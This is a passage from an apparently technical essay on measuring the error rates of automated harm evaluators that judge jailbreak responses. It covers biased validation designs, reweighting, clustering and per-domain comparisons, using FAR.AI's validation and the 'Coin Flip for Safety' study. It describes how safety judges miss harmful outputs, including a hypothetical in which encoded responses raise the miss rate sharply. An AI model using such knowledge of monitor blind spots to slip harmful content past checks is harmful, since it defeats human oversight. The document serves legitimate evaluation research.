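The bias remains even when the reviewer is never wrong. The FDA gives a worked example in which 220 people take a new test and an existing one, which disagree on nine people. A perfect third test sides with the new test on eight of the nine. But six infected people tested negative on both of the original tests, and one uninfected person tested positive on both, so the third test never checks those seven. The resulting error rates for the new test, calculated from the agency's counts, are:

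| New test compared with | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Existing test | 4 of 44 (9.1%) | 5 of 176 (2.8%) |
| Existing test, corrected where the two disagreed | 1 of 46 (2.2%) | 0 of 174 (0%) |
| The truth | 7 of 51 (13.7%) | 1 of 169 (0.6%) |

Every correction was right, but together they moved the miss rate further from the truth and the false-positive rate closer to it. According to Alonzo and Pepe, *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (Green, Black and Johnson, 1998) found the same pattern more generally: discrepant analysis estimates the false-positive rate reasonably well but the miss rate badly. This happens because uninfected people usually far outnumber infected ones, so a few hidden cases hardly change the false-positive rate but can make up a large part of the misses. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant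 analysis* (1998) also reports that the bias in the measured ability to detect positives is especially sensitive to the share of positive samples when that share is low. Harmful cases are often similarly rare in the data that harm evaluators judge.

### The case for reviewing disagreements anyway

Reviewing only the disagreements takes less work. FAR.AI's reviewers read 84 responses instead of 600, and the invented team would need to read only six out of 200. A reviewer is also more likely to find a wrong label among the disagreements than among the agreements, so each reading corrects more errors. According to Alonzo and Pepe, some researchers kept using discrepant analysis because they considered it better than relying on a reference they knew was faulty.

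Reviewing the disagreements can remove nearly all of the distortion caused by human errors if those errors are random slips. Suppose an evaluator misses 5 of 20 harmful responses and wrongly flags 1 of 180 harmless ones, and raters mislabel 3% of each kind, independently of the evaluator's mistakes. Measured against the raters' labels, the evaluator would miss, on average, about 10.2 of the 24.8 responses labelled harmful, or 41%. If careful reviewers then settled every disagreement correctly, the measured miss rate would fall to about 24%, close to the true 25%.

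The result changes if the raters miss some of the same harmful responses as the evaluator. Suppose the raters make no random mistakes but overlook three of the five harmful responses that the evaluator missed. The first comparison then gives two misses among 17 harmful responses, or 12%, which is less than half the true rate, and a review of the disagreements can't find the three that both missed. Whether to trust a corrected miss rate depends mainly on how many errors the evaluator and the raters share, and the disagreements can't show that.

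The medical literature is divided along similar lines over discrepant analysis. Subtil and colleagues included the method in their comparison despite the criticism and found it preferable in some scenarios. Alonzo and Pepe report that Green and colleagues found it sometimes less biased than an uncorrected comparison with culture, but that the bias could be even larger when the third test was imperfect. Others had defended the method by arguing that it estimates false positives with little appreciable bias, a claim Hadgu (2001) disputed in *Discrepant analysis*. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, notes that the method is typically not recommended.

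The FDA takes the strictest position. In nonbinding guidance that it lists as final, it advises against using the corrected results to estimate accuracy or agreement, and recommends reporting the original table. It says that it knows of no valid way to estimate error rates by settling only the disagreements, and that repeating the reference method on the disputed cases gives no useful information about performance. FAR.AI's second pass comes close to such a repetition, since people with the same instructions redid the labelling. The calculation above suggests that the FDA's view is too strict for random slips, but the agency is right about errors that a second rater would repeat.

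Timm and colleagues published the error rates from before and after the review, so readers can see how much the review changed them. They use the later figures in the main text. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study by the developers of a medical test for joint infections, investigated the disagreements and described the findings, but calculated the test's performance from the original results. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* shows that researchers still score tests against corrected results. It re-tested disputed samples for four viruses with a third method and used the majority result of the three methods as the reference. The new test was one of the three, so its own results helped determine the reference it was scored against.

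### Checking the labels without favouring the evaluator

The most direct remedy is to also relabel some of the agreements. The FDA describes a design in which researchers apply the best available reference to every disagreement and to a random sample of agreements. The ordinary formulas give wrong results on this sample because disagreements are overrepresented. Alonzo and Pepe correct for this by dividing each count by the fraction of those cases that was sampled.

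FAR.AI could, for example, have relabelled 66 of the 330 responses that both sides called harmless. Each harmful response in that sample would represent five in the full group. If the reviewers found two, the estimate would be ten harmful responses that both sides missed, and the miss rate would be 68 of 256, or 26.6%. Finding none would not rule out shared errors, but by the rule of three it would limit them to about 4.5% of the group, or 15 responses, and the miss rate to about 28%.

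The reviewers should also check some of the 186 responses that both sides called harmful, since any that are actually harmless are hidden false positives. Mixing these with the disputed responses also helps because reviewers who know that every response is disputed may second-guess the first label even if they can't see it.

Another remedy is to have several raters label every response and take the majority view. If three raters each err independently on 3% of responses, the majority is wrong on only about 0.3%. The perfect evaluator that seemed to miss 22% of harmful responses would then appear to miss about 2%. The team can get the same labels by asking for a third opinion only when the first two raters differ, which takes about 412 readings for 200 responses instead of 600. The evaluator's verdict doesn't affect which responses get another reading, so this procedure avoids the bias of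 discrepant analysis.

A majority vote does not help if none of the raters has the necessary expertise. The FDA suggests that in such cases an expert panel construct a reference standard independently of the new test's results, ideally before anyone collects samples. For a harm evaluator, this would mean having specialists settle the criteria and label the technical responses without seeing the evaluator's verdicts.

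A *composite reference* combines several imperfect sources by a fixed rule that excludes the test under evaluation. Alonzo and Pepe illustrated it with data from 324 people tested for chlamydia. Judged against culture alone, the new test missed 3 of 23 infections, or 13%. Discrepant analysis, with a DNA test as the third test, reduced this to 2 of 26, or 8%. The composite counted a person as infected if either the culture or the DNA test was positive, so researchers also had to run the DNA test on the 294 people who had tested negative on both culture and the new test. Two were positive. Judged against the composite, the new test missed 5 of 29 infections, or 17%, more than twice the rate from discrepant analysis.

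The researchers could accept a positive result from either method because culture almost never gives a false positive. Human raters sometimes call harmless responses harmful, so accepting a single "harmful" vote can make an evaluator look worse than it is. If two raters each mislabel 3% of responses and one "harmful" vote is enough, the perfect evaluator in the 200-response example appears to miss 35% of harmful responses. If both raters have to agree on harm, it appears to miss less than 1%. The stricter rule also adds little work, because the second rater needs to read only the 25 or so responses that the first called harmful. But it labels about 6% of the truly harmful responses harmless, and any of these that the evaluator also missed are not counted as misses.

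## Which responses should humans label?

Even careful labels give a badly wrong error rate if the team labels an unrepresentative mix of responses and doesn't correct for it when calculating the rate. The simplest option is a *simple random sample*, in which every response the evaluator has judged is equally likely to go to a rater. Because harmful responses are often rare, many teams instead label a larger share of the responses the evaluator flagged than of the rest.

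Suppose the invented evaluator has judged 10,000 responses, with exactly the same rates as in the sample of 200. It has flagged 800 responses, of which 750 are harmful, and left 9,200 unflagged, of which 250 are harmful. A team can afford 200 labels. On average, it would get these results from a random sample and from a sample with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses:

| | 200 at random | 100 flagged, 100 unflagged |
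|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful responses found | 20 | 96 |
| Misses found | 5 | 2.7 |
| Raw miss rate | 25% | 2.8% |
| Raw false-positive rate | 0.6% | 6.0% |

The balanced sample contains almost five times as many harmful responses as a random sample of the same size would, because 94% of flagged responses are harmful, compared with 10% of all responses. But the team labelled one in eight of the flagged responses and only one in 92 of the unflagged ones, so the sample overrepresents both the harmful responses that the evaluator caught and the harmless ones that it wrongly flagged. As a result, the raw miss rate is about a ninth of the true rate, and the raw false-positive rate is about eleven times the true rate.

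The balanced sample also finds fewer misses, because every miss is an unflagged response and this sample has only 100 of those, compared with about 184 in the random one. But it gives a more precise estimate of the share of flags that are correct. If humans confirm 15 of the 16 flags in the random sample, the Wilson interval for that share is 72% to 99%. If they confirm 94 of the 100 in the balanced sample, it is 88% to 97%. A team should therefore label more flagged responses if it wants to know whether it can trust a flag, and mostly unflagged ones if it is worried about misses.

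### Reweighting by the flag rate

The team can correct the raw rates if it knows the *flag rate*, the share of all responses that the evaluator flags. This needs no human labels, since the evaluator has already judged every response and the team only has to count. Let

- F be the flag rate,
- R be the share of flagged responses that humans call harmful, and
- U be the share of unflagged responses that humans call harmful.

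Out of N responses, the evaluator flags F × N and leaves (1 − F) × N unflagged. The number of harmful responses it catches is therefore F × N × R, and the number it misses is (1 − F) × N × U. The miss rate is the misses divided by all harmful responses, caught and missed. N appears in every term and cancels, which leaves

miss rate = (1 − F) × U / [F × R + (1 − F) × U]

In the balanced sample, F is 8%, R is 93.75% and U is about 2.7%. The numerator is 0.92 × 0.027, or about 0.025, and the denominator is 0.075 + 0.025, so the miss rate is 25%, as it should be. By the same reasoning, the false-positive rate is F(1 − R) / [F(1 − R) + (1 − F)(1 − U)].

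The correction removes the bias, but the estimate is still imprecise when the sample contains few misses. Each miss among the 100 unflagged responses represents 92 in the full set, so the estimated miss rate is about 20% with two misses and about 27% with three. About 6% of such samples would contain no misses, and the estimate would then be zero.

Many evaluators return a score, which a team can use to find more misses with the same number of labels. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,200 unflagged responses scored just below the threshold and contain 200 of the 250 misses. If the team labels 100 of those 1,000 and 100 of the remaining 8,200, it will find about 21 misses, compared with about five if it labels 200 unflagged responses at random. For FAR.AI's evaluator, the near-threshold group might be the responses that passed two of the three tests.

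Statisticians call this *stratified sampling*. The team divides the responses into groups, samples each group at its own rate, and weights each label by the number of responses it represents. Here the weight is 10 near the threshold and 82 elsewhere. The large weights are risky because a single miss among the low-scoring responses adds 82 to the estimated total.

Weights work only if the team picks responses at random within each stratum. If someone chose the unflagged responses because they looked suspicious, U would be too high for unflagged responses as a whole, and weighting by the flag rate could not correct it. *Adversarial* selection like this can still help find examples. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of subjectivity in language-model judges, had seven people rate 23 pairs of responses, 21 chosen because models disagreed about which response was better. It treats the results as evidence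 that humans disagree in similar ways, but not as an estimate of how often they do so in a random population.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers face the same problem when only some patients receive the definitive test. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, describe *partial verification bias*, which arises when patients who test positive are more likely to get the definitive test and the study leaves out everyone who didn't get it. They cite a study of 1,366 children, all of whom had their appendix removed. Of those with appendicitis, 96% had pain in the lower right abdomen, as did 95% of those without, so the pain seemed useless for diagnosis. But surgeons seldom operated on children without such pain, so the study left out most of the children who had neither the pain nor appendicitis.

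This kind of selection makes a test look better at detecting disease and worse at clearing healthy people than it is. For a harm evaluator, the measured miss rate is too low and the false-positive rate too high, as in the balanced sample. A team that labelled only flagged responses would get a miss rate of 0% and a false-positive rate of 100%, however good its evaluator was.

Kohn and colleagues point out that a sample chosen by test result can show how often positive and negative results are correct, but researchers also need the overall share of positive results to estimate the test's error rates among sick and healthy people. For a harm evaluator, the flag rate is that share.

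Choosing patients by their true condition causes the opposite problem. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of spinal abscesses that included two unaffected patients for every affected one. Five of the 63 affected patients and one of the 126 unaffected patients had a classic set of three symptoms, so the study reported that 83% of patients with the symptoms had an abscess. That figure holds only where a third of all patients, with or without the symptoms, have abscesses. If one in 100 did, it would be about 9%.

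A team may do something similar by assembling a validation set of 100 known harmful and 100 known harmless responses from older labelled data. The evaluator's miss rate and false-positive rate on this set need no reweighting, provided that the harmful responses are typical of harmful responses in general and the harmless ones are typical of harmless responses. But about 99% of the invented evaluator's flags would be correct on this set, compared with 94% among the 10,000 responses. The gap would be much larger if harmful responses were rarer among the 10,000.

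### FAR.AI's two samples

FAR.AI sampled its 600 responses in two ways. Timm and colleagues drew 400 from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had often given harmful help in preliminary runs. They stratified by dataset, evaluator verdict, model and harm domain, aimed for a balance of flagged and unflagged responses, and sampled at random within each stratum. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had rarely given such help, so the researchers drew 100 responses at random from each, without balancing by verdict or domain.

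After the review of disagreements, the 400 stratified responses break down as follows, by subtraction from the published counts:

| | Harmful | Not harmful | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Flagged** | 188 | 6 | 194 |
| **Not flagged** | 58 | 148 | 206 |
| **Total** | 246 | 154 | 400 |

The raw miss rate is 58 of 246, or 24%. It would equal the miss rate among all responses in the preliminary runs only if the evaluator had flagged nearly half of them. The account of the validation mentions neither a flag rate for those runs nor any weights, and the published rates are simple ratios of the pooled counts.

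To see how much this could matter, assume a flag rate of 10%. R is 188/194, or 96.9%, and U is 58/206, or 28.2%. Out of 1,000 responses, the evaluator would flag 100, of which about 97 would be harmful. Of the 900 it did not flag, about 253 would be harmful. The miss rate would then be 253 of 350, or about 72%. Other flag rates give very different results:

| Assumed flag rate | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
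|---|---:|---:|
| 48.5%, as in the sample | 24% | 3.9% |
| 25% | 47% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 72% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 85% | 0.2% |

Sampling error is small compared with the possible effect of the sampling plan. The Wilson interval for U is 22% to 35%, so at a flag rate of 10% the miss rate would be between about 68% and 76%. Timm and colleagues give an interval of 18.7% to 29.3% for the overall miss rate, which is far too narrow to cover the possible effect of the sampling plan.

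The 72% illustrates that effect, and FAR.AI's real miss rate may be much lower. R, U and the flag rate must all come from the same set of responses. If the evaluator flagged 10% of a different set because the models refused nearly everything, far fewer than 28% of the unflagged responses in that set would be harmful. Using one flag rate for all 400 responses is also a simplification, because the plan has 40 strata (two datasets, two verdicts, two models and five domains), and each should have its own weight.

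The weights could even reverse a comparison between models. The evaluator's raw miss rate was slightly higher for Gemini (24.7%) than for Grok (23.0%). But humans judged 37 of Grok's 102 unflagged responses harmful, compared with 21 of Gemini's 104. If both models had a flag rate of 10%, the miss rates would be about 77% for Grok and 66% for Gemini. If Grok's flag rate were 20% and Gemini's stayed at 10%, Grok's miss rate would be about 60%, below Gemini's 66%. The raw rates therefore can't establish that misses leave the models' relative standing unchanged, though Timm and colleagues take the cross-model comparison of error rates as a sign that they do.

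The same correction applies to the evaluator in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, whose validation set was also balanced by verdict. Of the 100 responses it flagged, 99 had a human label of unsafe, as did 13 of the 100 it did not flag. If it flagged 10% of responses, its miss rate would be 54% instead of 11.6%.

The random audit of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 needs no such correction within each model. After the review, none of its 200 responses was labeled harmful, so there were no misses. The evaluator had flagged two of them, both wrongly. By the rule of three, the 198 unflagged responses put an upper bound of about 1.5% on the share of such responses that are harmful. This suggests that little harm went unnoticed in those runs, but the audit can't be used to estimate the miss rate, because an evaluator that never flagged a harmful response would have produced the same result.

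Pooling the two samples also makes the overall false-positive rate depend on how many responses the researchers chose to take from each. The 2.3% rate combines 6 of 154 in the stratified sample (3.9%) with 2 of 200 in the audit (1.0%), so a different split of the same 600 labels would have changed it.

### Responses that share a prompt

A random sample of responses can still contain less information than its size suggests. Suppose the invented team's 200 responses are ten answers to each of 20 prompts. If the evaluator misjudges one answer about a chemical, it will probably misjudge other answers about that chemical too, so the team learns less from ten verdicts on one prompt than from ten verdicts on different prompts.

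The *within-prompt correlation*, ρ, measures the repetition. It is 0 if an error on one response makes an error on another response to the same prompt no more likely, and 1 if the evaluator always gets all the responses to a prompt right or all of them wrong. Let v be the variance of a single result, scored 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. For m responses to one prompt, the variance of the number of errors is the sum of the m separate variances plus a covariance of ρ × v for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs:

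m × v + m × (m − 1) × ρ × v = m × v × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

If the responses were independent, the variance would be m × v. The correlation inflates it by the factor in square brackets, called the *design effect*. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent responses that would carry as much information.

With ten responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. The effective sample size is then 200/3.7, or about 54. For six disagreements in 200, the Wilson interval was 1.4% to 6.4%. With the same observed rate of 3% but a sample size of 54, the interval widens to about 0.7% to 11.5%.

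Labelling more responses to the same prompts hardly helps. With 100 responses to each of the 20 prompts, the team would have 2,000 labels but an effective sample size of only 65, and adding more responses could never raise it above 67 (20 divided by 0.3). With one response to each of 200 prompts, the effective sample size would be 200, as long as nothing else linked the responses. A team with a fixed labelling budget should therefore spread it over as many prompts as possible.

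The team has to estimate the correlation ρ from its own data, which is hard with only six disagreements. A common alternative that does not need a value for ρ is the *cluster bootstrap*. It repeatedly draws whole groups of related responses with replacement, recalculates the rate each time, and uses the spread of the results as the interval, but it is unreliable with few groups. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) resampled by source to compare the accuracy of two automated judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) resampled by trajectory, keeping related attempts together, to measure how much judges agreed on 517 coding attempts.

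FAR.AI's responses are also somewhat related. The two datasets contain 360 harmful requests between them, so at least 240 of the 600 responses must repeat a request already in the sample. If the responses were spread evenly over the requests, a correlation of 0.3 between responses to the same request would reduce the effective sample size modestly, to about 500. Responses to the same jailbreak technique may also resemble each other, which would reduce it further. Timm and colleagues use an effective sample size elsewhere in the report to discount near-duplicate jailbreaks when estimating an attacker's costs, but they treat all the responses as independent when calculating their validation intervals.

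### When the model, the attack or the data changes

Weights and effective sample sizes help a team estimate how the evaluator performs on the set of responses from which the team sampled, but not how it will perform on responses from a new model, under a new attack or on a new subject.

Suppose an evaluator misses 10% of harmful responses in plain English and 60% of those in some encoded form. If 5% of the harmful responses are encoded, the overall miss rate is 12.5%. A team that finds 250 misses among 2,000 harmful responses gets a Wilson interval of 11.1% to 14.0%. If attackers then change tactics so that half of the harmful responses are encoded, the miss rate rises to 35%. The interval was correct for the original mix, but it was calculated only from the counts in that sample, so it doesn't account for a different mix. Labelling ten times as many responses from the original mix would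 only have narrowed the interval around 12.5%.

A judge's reliability can depend on the style of the responses and on which model wrote them. *Know Thy Judge*, a 2025 study by Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, found that changing only the style of a model's output could shift an error rate of commonly used safety judges by up to 24 percentage points. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, a judge based on GPT-4.1-mini agreed with humans noticeably less on responses from DeepSeek and Qwen3 than on those from the other three models tested.

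The average agreement rate can also hide differences between conditions. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 agreed with the consensus of two human raters on 94.8% of 97 responses, and all five errors were false positives. But in one control condition of the wider experiment, the classifier labeled 32.3% of responses as successful attacks, while human raters found far fewer.

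### A Coin Flip for Safety

The most pessimistic evidence comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that automated judges perform "only slightly better than a random coin-flip" when researchers use them to measure attacks on language models. Schwinn and colleagues used five attack methods to put 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, to four open-weight models. One method was to ask directly and sample repeatedly. They compared human labels with the verdicts of four judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3.

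The researchers supplied 2,370 of the study's 6,642 human labels, and hired labellers supplied the other 4,272. One passage gives the total as 6,442, but the two batches add up to 6,642. Labellers scored responses from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or more counted as harmful. The hired labellers first had to pass a ten-question quiz. The researchers checked 90 labels and agreed with 95% of them.

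The main accuracy figures come from a subset of 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each pair of model and attack. Random guessing would be right half the time on this subset. The four judges averaged 57% according to the text, or 53% according to a figure caption. JailJudge did little better when the researchers varied its threshold. On responses from Llama 3.1 8B, the probability that it scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack. Averaging the judges' scores did not solve the problem. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the humans.

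The sampling plan limits what these results mean. Before any human labelling, Schwinn and colleagues ran a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, on all the responses and kept only those it flagged. They did so because most attack attempts fail and raters would have spent nearly all their time on obvious refusals. Humans then labelled 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful and 5,205 harmless. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong counts, but 22% were harmful.)

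Every harmless response in the study is therefore one that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged as harmful. StrongREJECT would score exactly 50% on the balanced subset, because it had flagged everything in it, even if it were right about 99% of all attack responses. Any judge that shares StrongREJECT's mistakes would also have its score pulled towards 50%. The study's results suggest that judges do share mistakes. One judge with an overall accuracy of 54% was right on only 17% of the responses that all the other judges had got wrong.

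A judge can agree with humans only about half the time on this subset and still agree with them often on a random sample. If it agrees with them on 99% of refusals and half of all other responses, and 90% of responses are refusals, it will agree with them 94% of the time overall. Mu found agreement of 88.3% for the HarmBench classifier and 89.5% for a rubric-based version of StrongREJECT on 400 responses that included refusals.

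But refusals don't explain the whole difference. On Mu's other dataset, which contained no refusals, StrongREJECT agreed with humans on 93.0% of responses. Excluding refusals is less selective than keeping only responses a judge has flagged, and the two studies also used different models, attacks, versions of StrongREJECT and definitions of harm. Together, the studies show that an evaluator's measured accuracy depends strongly on which responses are chosen.

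The study's evidence about flags is more convincing than its general conclusion about judges. Researchers calculate how often an attack succeeds by counting flagged responses, and in this study nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags were wrong according to the human labels. The share of wrong flags also depends on how rare harmful responses are. One of the attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. If ten of those 10,000 attempts produced harmful responses, and a judge caught all ten but wrongly flagged 0.5% of the rest, only about one flag in six would be correct.

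The evidence that accuracy varies with the model and the attack is weaker than it looks. For example, Schwinn and colleagues note that the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of the directly prompted responses from Llama 3.1 8B but on 58% of those from a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters. The balanced subset has about 137 responses for each pair of model and attack, so a 13-point gap is only slightly more than two standard errors. With 80 combinations of judge, model and attack to choose from, some gaps of that size would appear by chance. The responses also come from only 100 requests, which makes the real uncertainty larger.

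Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that their findings apply to the combinations they tested, and that new attacks or defences may cause different problems. The machine-learning conference ICML accepted the paper as a poster, but nobody seems to have published a direct reply. *The Great Pretender* (2026), which studies randomness in jailbreak results, repeats the coin-flip conclusion as background without testing or disputing it.

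A change of model also affects FAR.AI's leaderboard. Its headline results cover Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, but only Gemini was among the four models in the validation. The evaluator may work just as well on the newer models, but the 600 labels can't confirm it. Labeling a fresh random sample whenever the model or the attack changes would address this. If the evaluator flags almost none of a model's responses, and humans find no harm in 100 random unflagged ones, then probably no more than about 3% of the model's responses are harmful ones that the evaluator missed.

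## Can a few disagreements show which harm categories the evaluator gets wrong?

An overall error rate is an average over harm categories, so an evaluator can have a tolerable miss rate overall while missing most of the harmful responses about, say, explosives. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), which deals with tests of AI agents, cites a benchmark in which some models led the ranking averaged over scenarios, but none was consistently best in every scenario. Developers want to find an evaluator's weak categories so they can rewrite its instructions or treat its results in those categories with more caution. But splitting a validation set by category also splits the evaluator's few errors, and the smaller counts are easy to misread.

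The crudest method is to count disagreements per category, which doesn't separate misses from false positives. After FAR.AI's review, the evaluator and the humans disagreed on 13 chemical responses and 13 radiological or nuclear ones. The chemical disagreements were eight misses and five false positives, while the radiological and nuclear ones were eleven misses and two false positives. The false-positive rate was 7.6% in the chemical domain and 2.2% in the radiological and nuclear domain.

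Disagreement rates for each category can still mislead, because they depend on how many of the responses are harmful. The evaluator disagreed with humans on 25% of the biological responses (20 of 80) and 4% of the cyber ones (5 of 136), but humans had called 75% of the biological responses harmful, compared with 32% of the cyber ones. Overall, the evaluator missed 23.6% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless ones. With those same error rates in both domains, it would have disagreed with humans on about 18% of the biological responses and 9% of the cyber ones. Misses and false positives therefore have to be compared separately.

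The miss rate for a single category may be calculated from only a few harmful responses. If the invented team's 200 responses are spread evenly over five categories, each category has 40 responses, of which about four are harmful. The Wilson interval for the miss rate is 15% to 85% in a category with two misses among four harmful responses, and 0% to 49% in a category with no misses. The two categories could therefore easily have the same true miss rate.

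### Chance helps to pick the worst category

Suppose an evaluator is equally good at five categories of the same size and composition, and 10 disagreements fall among them at random. Each category gets two on average, but at least one category will get four or more about 57% of the time, and five or more about 16% of the time.

The chance is as high as 57% because any of the five categories could be the one with four or more disagreements. For a category named in advance, such as chemistry, the binomial formula gives a chance of only 12%. Adding the chances for all five categories gives 60%, and subtracting the chance that two categories both reach four leaves 57%. A team that notices chemistry's four disagreements only after looking at its results should compare them with the 57%, because it would have remarked on four in any other category too.

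If an evaluator has no weak category, six disagreements, as in the invented example, will still put at least half in some category about 48% of the time and leave at least one category with none about 88% of the time. A team should therefore expect a chart with one tall bar and one or two empty categories from such an evaluator.

### FAR.AI's results by domain

FAR.AI's validation has far more errors to divide among its five domains. These are the rates after the review of disagreements, with 95% Wilson intervals:

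| Domain | False positives | False-positive rate | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biological | 0 of 20 | 0.0% (0.0% to 16.1%) | 20 of 60 | 33.3% (22.7% to 45.9%) |
| Chemical | 5 of 66 | 7.6% (3.3% to 16.5%) | 8 of 42 | 19.0% (10.0% to 33.3%) |
| Cyber | 0 of 92 | 0.0% (0.0% to 4.0%) | 5 of 44 | 11.4% (5.0% to 24.0%) |
| Explosives | 1 of 85 | 1.2% (0.2% to 6.4%) | 14 of 52 | 26.9% (16.8% to 40.3%) |
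| Radiological and nuclear | 2 of 91 | 2.2% (0.6% to 7.7%) | 11 of 48 | 22.9% (13.3% to 36.5%) |
| **All** | 8 of 354 | 2.3% (1.1% to 4.4%) | 58 of 246 | 23.6% (18.7% to 29.3%) |

Timm and colleagues describe the false positives as "rare and localized", with the highest rate in chemistry and rates below 3% everywhere else. They also report that the miss rate was highest in biology and lowest in cyber. All of this is true of the 600 responses. Whether it is true of the evaluator depends on how easily chance could have produced the same pattern. (The rates also depend on how FAR.AI chose responses by verdict, which no test on these counts can correct.)

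The evaluator produced no false positives in biology, but the sample had only 20 harmless responses, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as 16%. If the rate were 7.6%, as in chemistry, a sample of 20 would still contain no false positives about 21% of the time. The evaluator also produced none in cyber, where the sample had 92 harmless responses, which puts the upper limit at 4%. The data therefore support the claim that false positives are less common in cyber than in chemistry, but not the same claim about biology.

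### Are chemistry's false positives more than chance?

Chemistry has five of the eight false positives but only 66 of the 354 harmless responses. *Fisher's exact test* gives the probability of such a concentration if the domain makes no difference. In that case, any set of eight harmless responses is as likely as any other to be the eight false positives. The probability that exactly k of them are chemical is the number of sets with k chemical responses divided by the number of all sets:

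C(66, k) × C(288, 8 − k) / C(354, 8)

The average would be 1.5 chemical false positives. The probability of exactly five is 0.0062, and six, seven and eight together add 0.0007. The total, about 0.007, is the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real difference. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

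But nobody singled out chemistry before the labelling, so any of the five domains could have produced a striking result. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%. This is the *multiple comparisons* problem. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. It works whether or not the tests are independent, because the chance of at least one false alarm can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. For chemistry, the corrected p-value is 5 × 0.007, or 0.035, which is still below 0.05.

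The *Holm correction* is less strict than Bonferroni. It multiplies the smallest p-value by five, the next smallest by four and so on, stopping at the first result that is no longer significant. If the second-smallest p-value were 0.012, Bonferroni would raise it to 0.06 and Holm only to 0.048. Holm therefore helps a team find a second or third weak category, but not the worst one, because both methods multiply the smallest p-value by five.

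Neither method determines how many comparisons to count. Timm and colleagues also single out domains by miss rate, so a strict reader might count ten comparisons, which raises chemistry's p-value to 0.07. A team that had named chemistry before anyone labelled a response would need no correction and could report 0.007. FAR.AI had some reason to suspect chemistry, because many chemical procedures have legitimate uses, but the same is true of explosives, where the evaluator made only one false positive in 85.

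The chemistry result is also fragile, because one more borderline response could have made it non-significant. If one of the five chemical false positives had fallen in another domain, the p-value would be 0.043, or about 0.21 after correction. If the reviewers had overturned the human label on one of the five, chemistry would have four of seven false positives and a corrected p-value of about 0.12. The reviewers did overturn one of the six chemical false positives in the first comparison. Before that review, chemistry had six of 10 false positives and a corrected p-value of 0.02, so the pattern does not depend on the review.

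It also matters which models the false positives came from. Two of the eight came from GPT-5.5, which was part of the random audit, and the published tables don't show their domains. The audit added only harmless responses, and probably not in equal numbers per domain. Assuming the 400 stratified responses were spread evenly over the five domains, the exact test on those alone gives an uncorrected p-value of 0.004 if neither of GPT-5.5's false positives was chemical and 0.16 if both were. The responses also share requests and jailbreak techniques, and five false positives on five different chemical requests would be better evidence of a weakness in chemistry than five on the same request. The published counts are therefore a good reason to examine chemistry more closely, but they don't prove that the evaluator is worse there.

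In the invented example, each category has four harmful responses, and the evaluator missed five responses in total. The same test would give evidence of a weak category only if the evaluator had missed all four harmful responses in it. Missing three of the four would give a p-value of 0.032, or 0.16 after correction.

### Do the miss rates differ between domains?

The misses look like better material, because there are 58 of them and the rates range from 11% to 33%. A *chi-square test* checks all five domains at once. It starts from the assumption that the miss rate is the same everywhere, at the overall 23.6%, which would mean about 14.1 misses in biology and 10.4 in cyber instead of the observed 20 and 5. For each domain, with O observed and E expected misses and an overall miss rate of p̄, it calculates

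(O − E)² / [E × (1 − p̄)]

and adds up the results. The total for FAR.AI's domains is 7.6. If the true rates were equal, sampling error alone would produce a total at least that large about 11% of the time.

The 58 misses are therefore weaker evidence of a difference between domains than the eight false positives are. Chemistry has more than three times as many false positives as an equal rate would predict, while biology has only 1.4 times as many misses. With fewer errors, a test can detect only larger differences, but a strong concentration can stand out even among a few errors. Testing biology's miss rate against that of the other four domains gives a p-value of about 0.04, or 0.2 after correction for five domains. The comparable corrected value for chemistry's false positives was 0.035.

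Observed miss rates differ most between biology and cyber, by 22 percentage points. Comparing only these two domains gives a p-value of about 0.01, but that overstates the evidence because they were picked as the most different of the ten pairs among the five domains. Correcting for this raises the p-value to about 0.1. Even if all five domains had the same true miss rate and 49 harmful responses each, the highest and lowest observed rates would differ by about 14 points on average.

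The result for biology also depends on which human labels are used. On the first labels, the test of equal miss rates gives a p-value of 0.048, just under the conventional 0.05 threshold, but biology doesn't stand out, because explosives and the radiological and nuclear domain have almost the same miss rate. Biology stands out after the review only because the reviewers overturned more misses in the other two domains. The low miss rate in cyber is more stable, since the reviewers changed none of its labels.

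A p-value of 0.11 doesn't show that the domains are equally hard for the evaluator. With a separate uniform prior for each domain, there is roughly a 70% chance that biology has the highest true miss rate, up from 20% before seeing the data. That may be enough to decide where to look first, though there is still roughly a 30% chance that another domain is worse.

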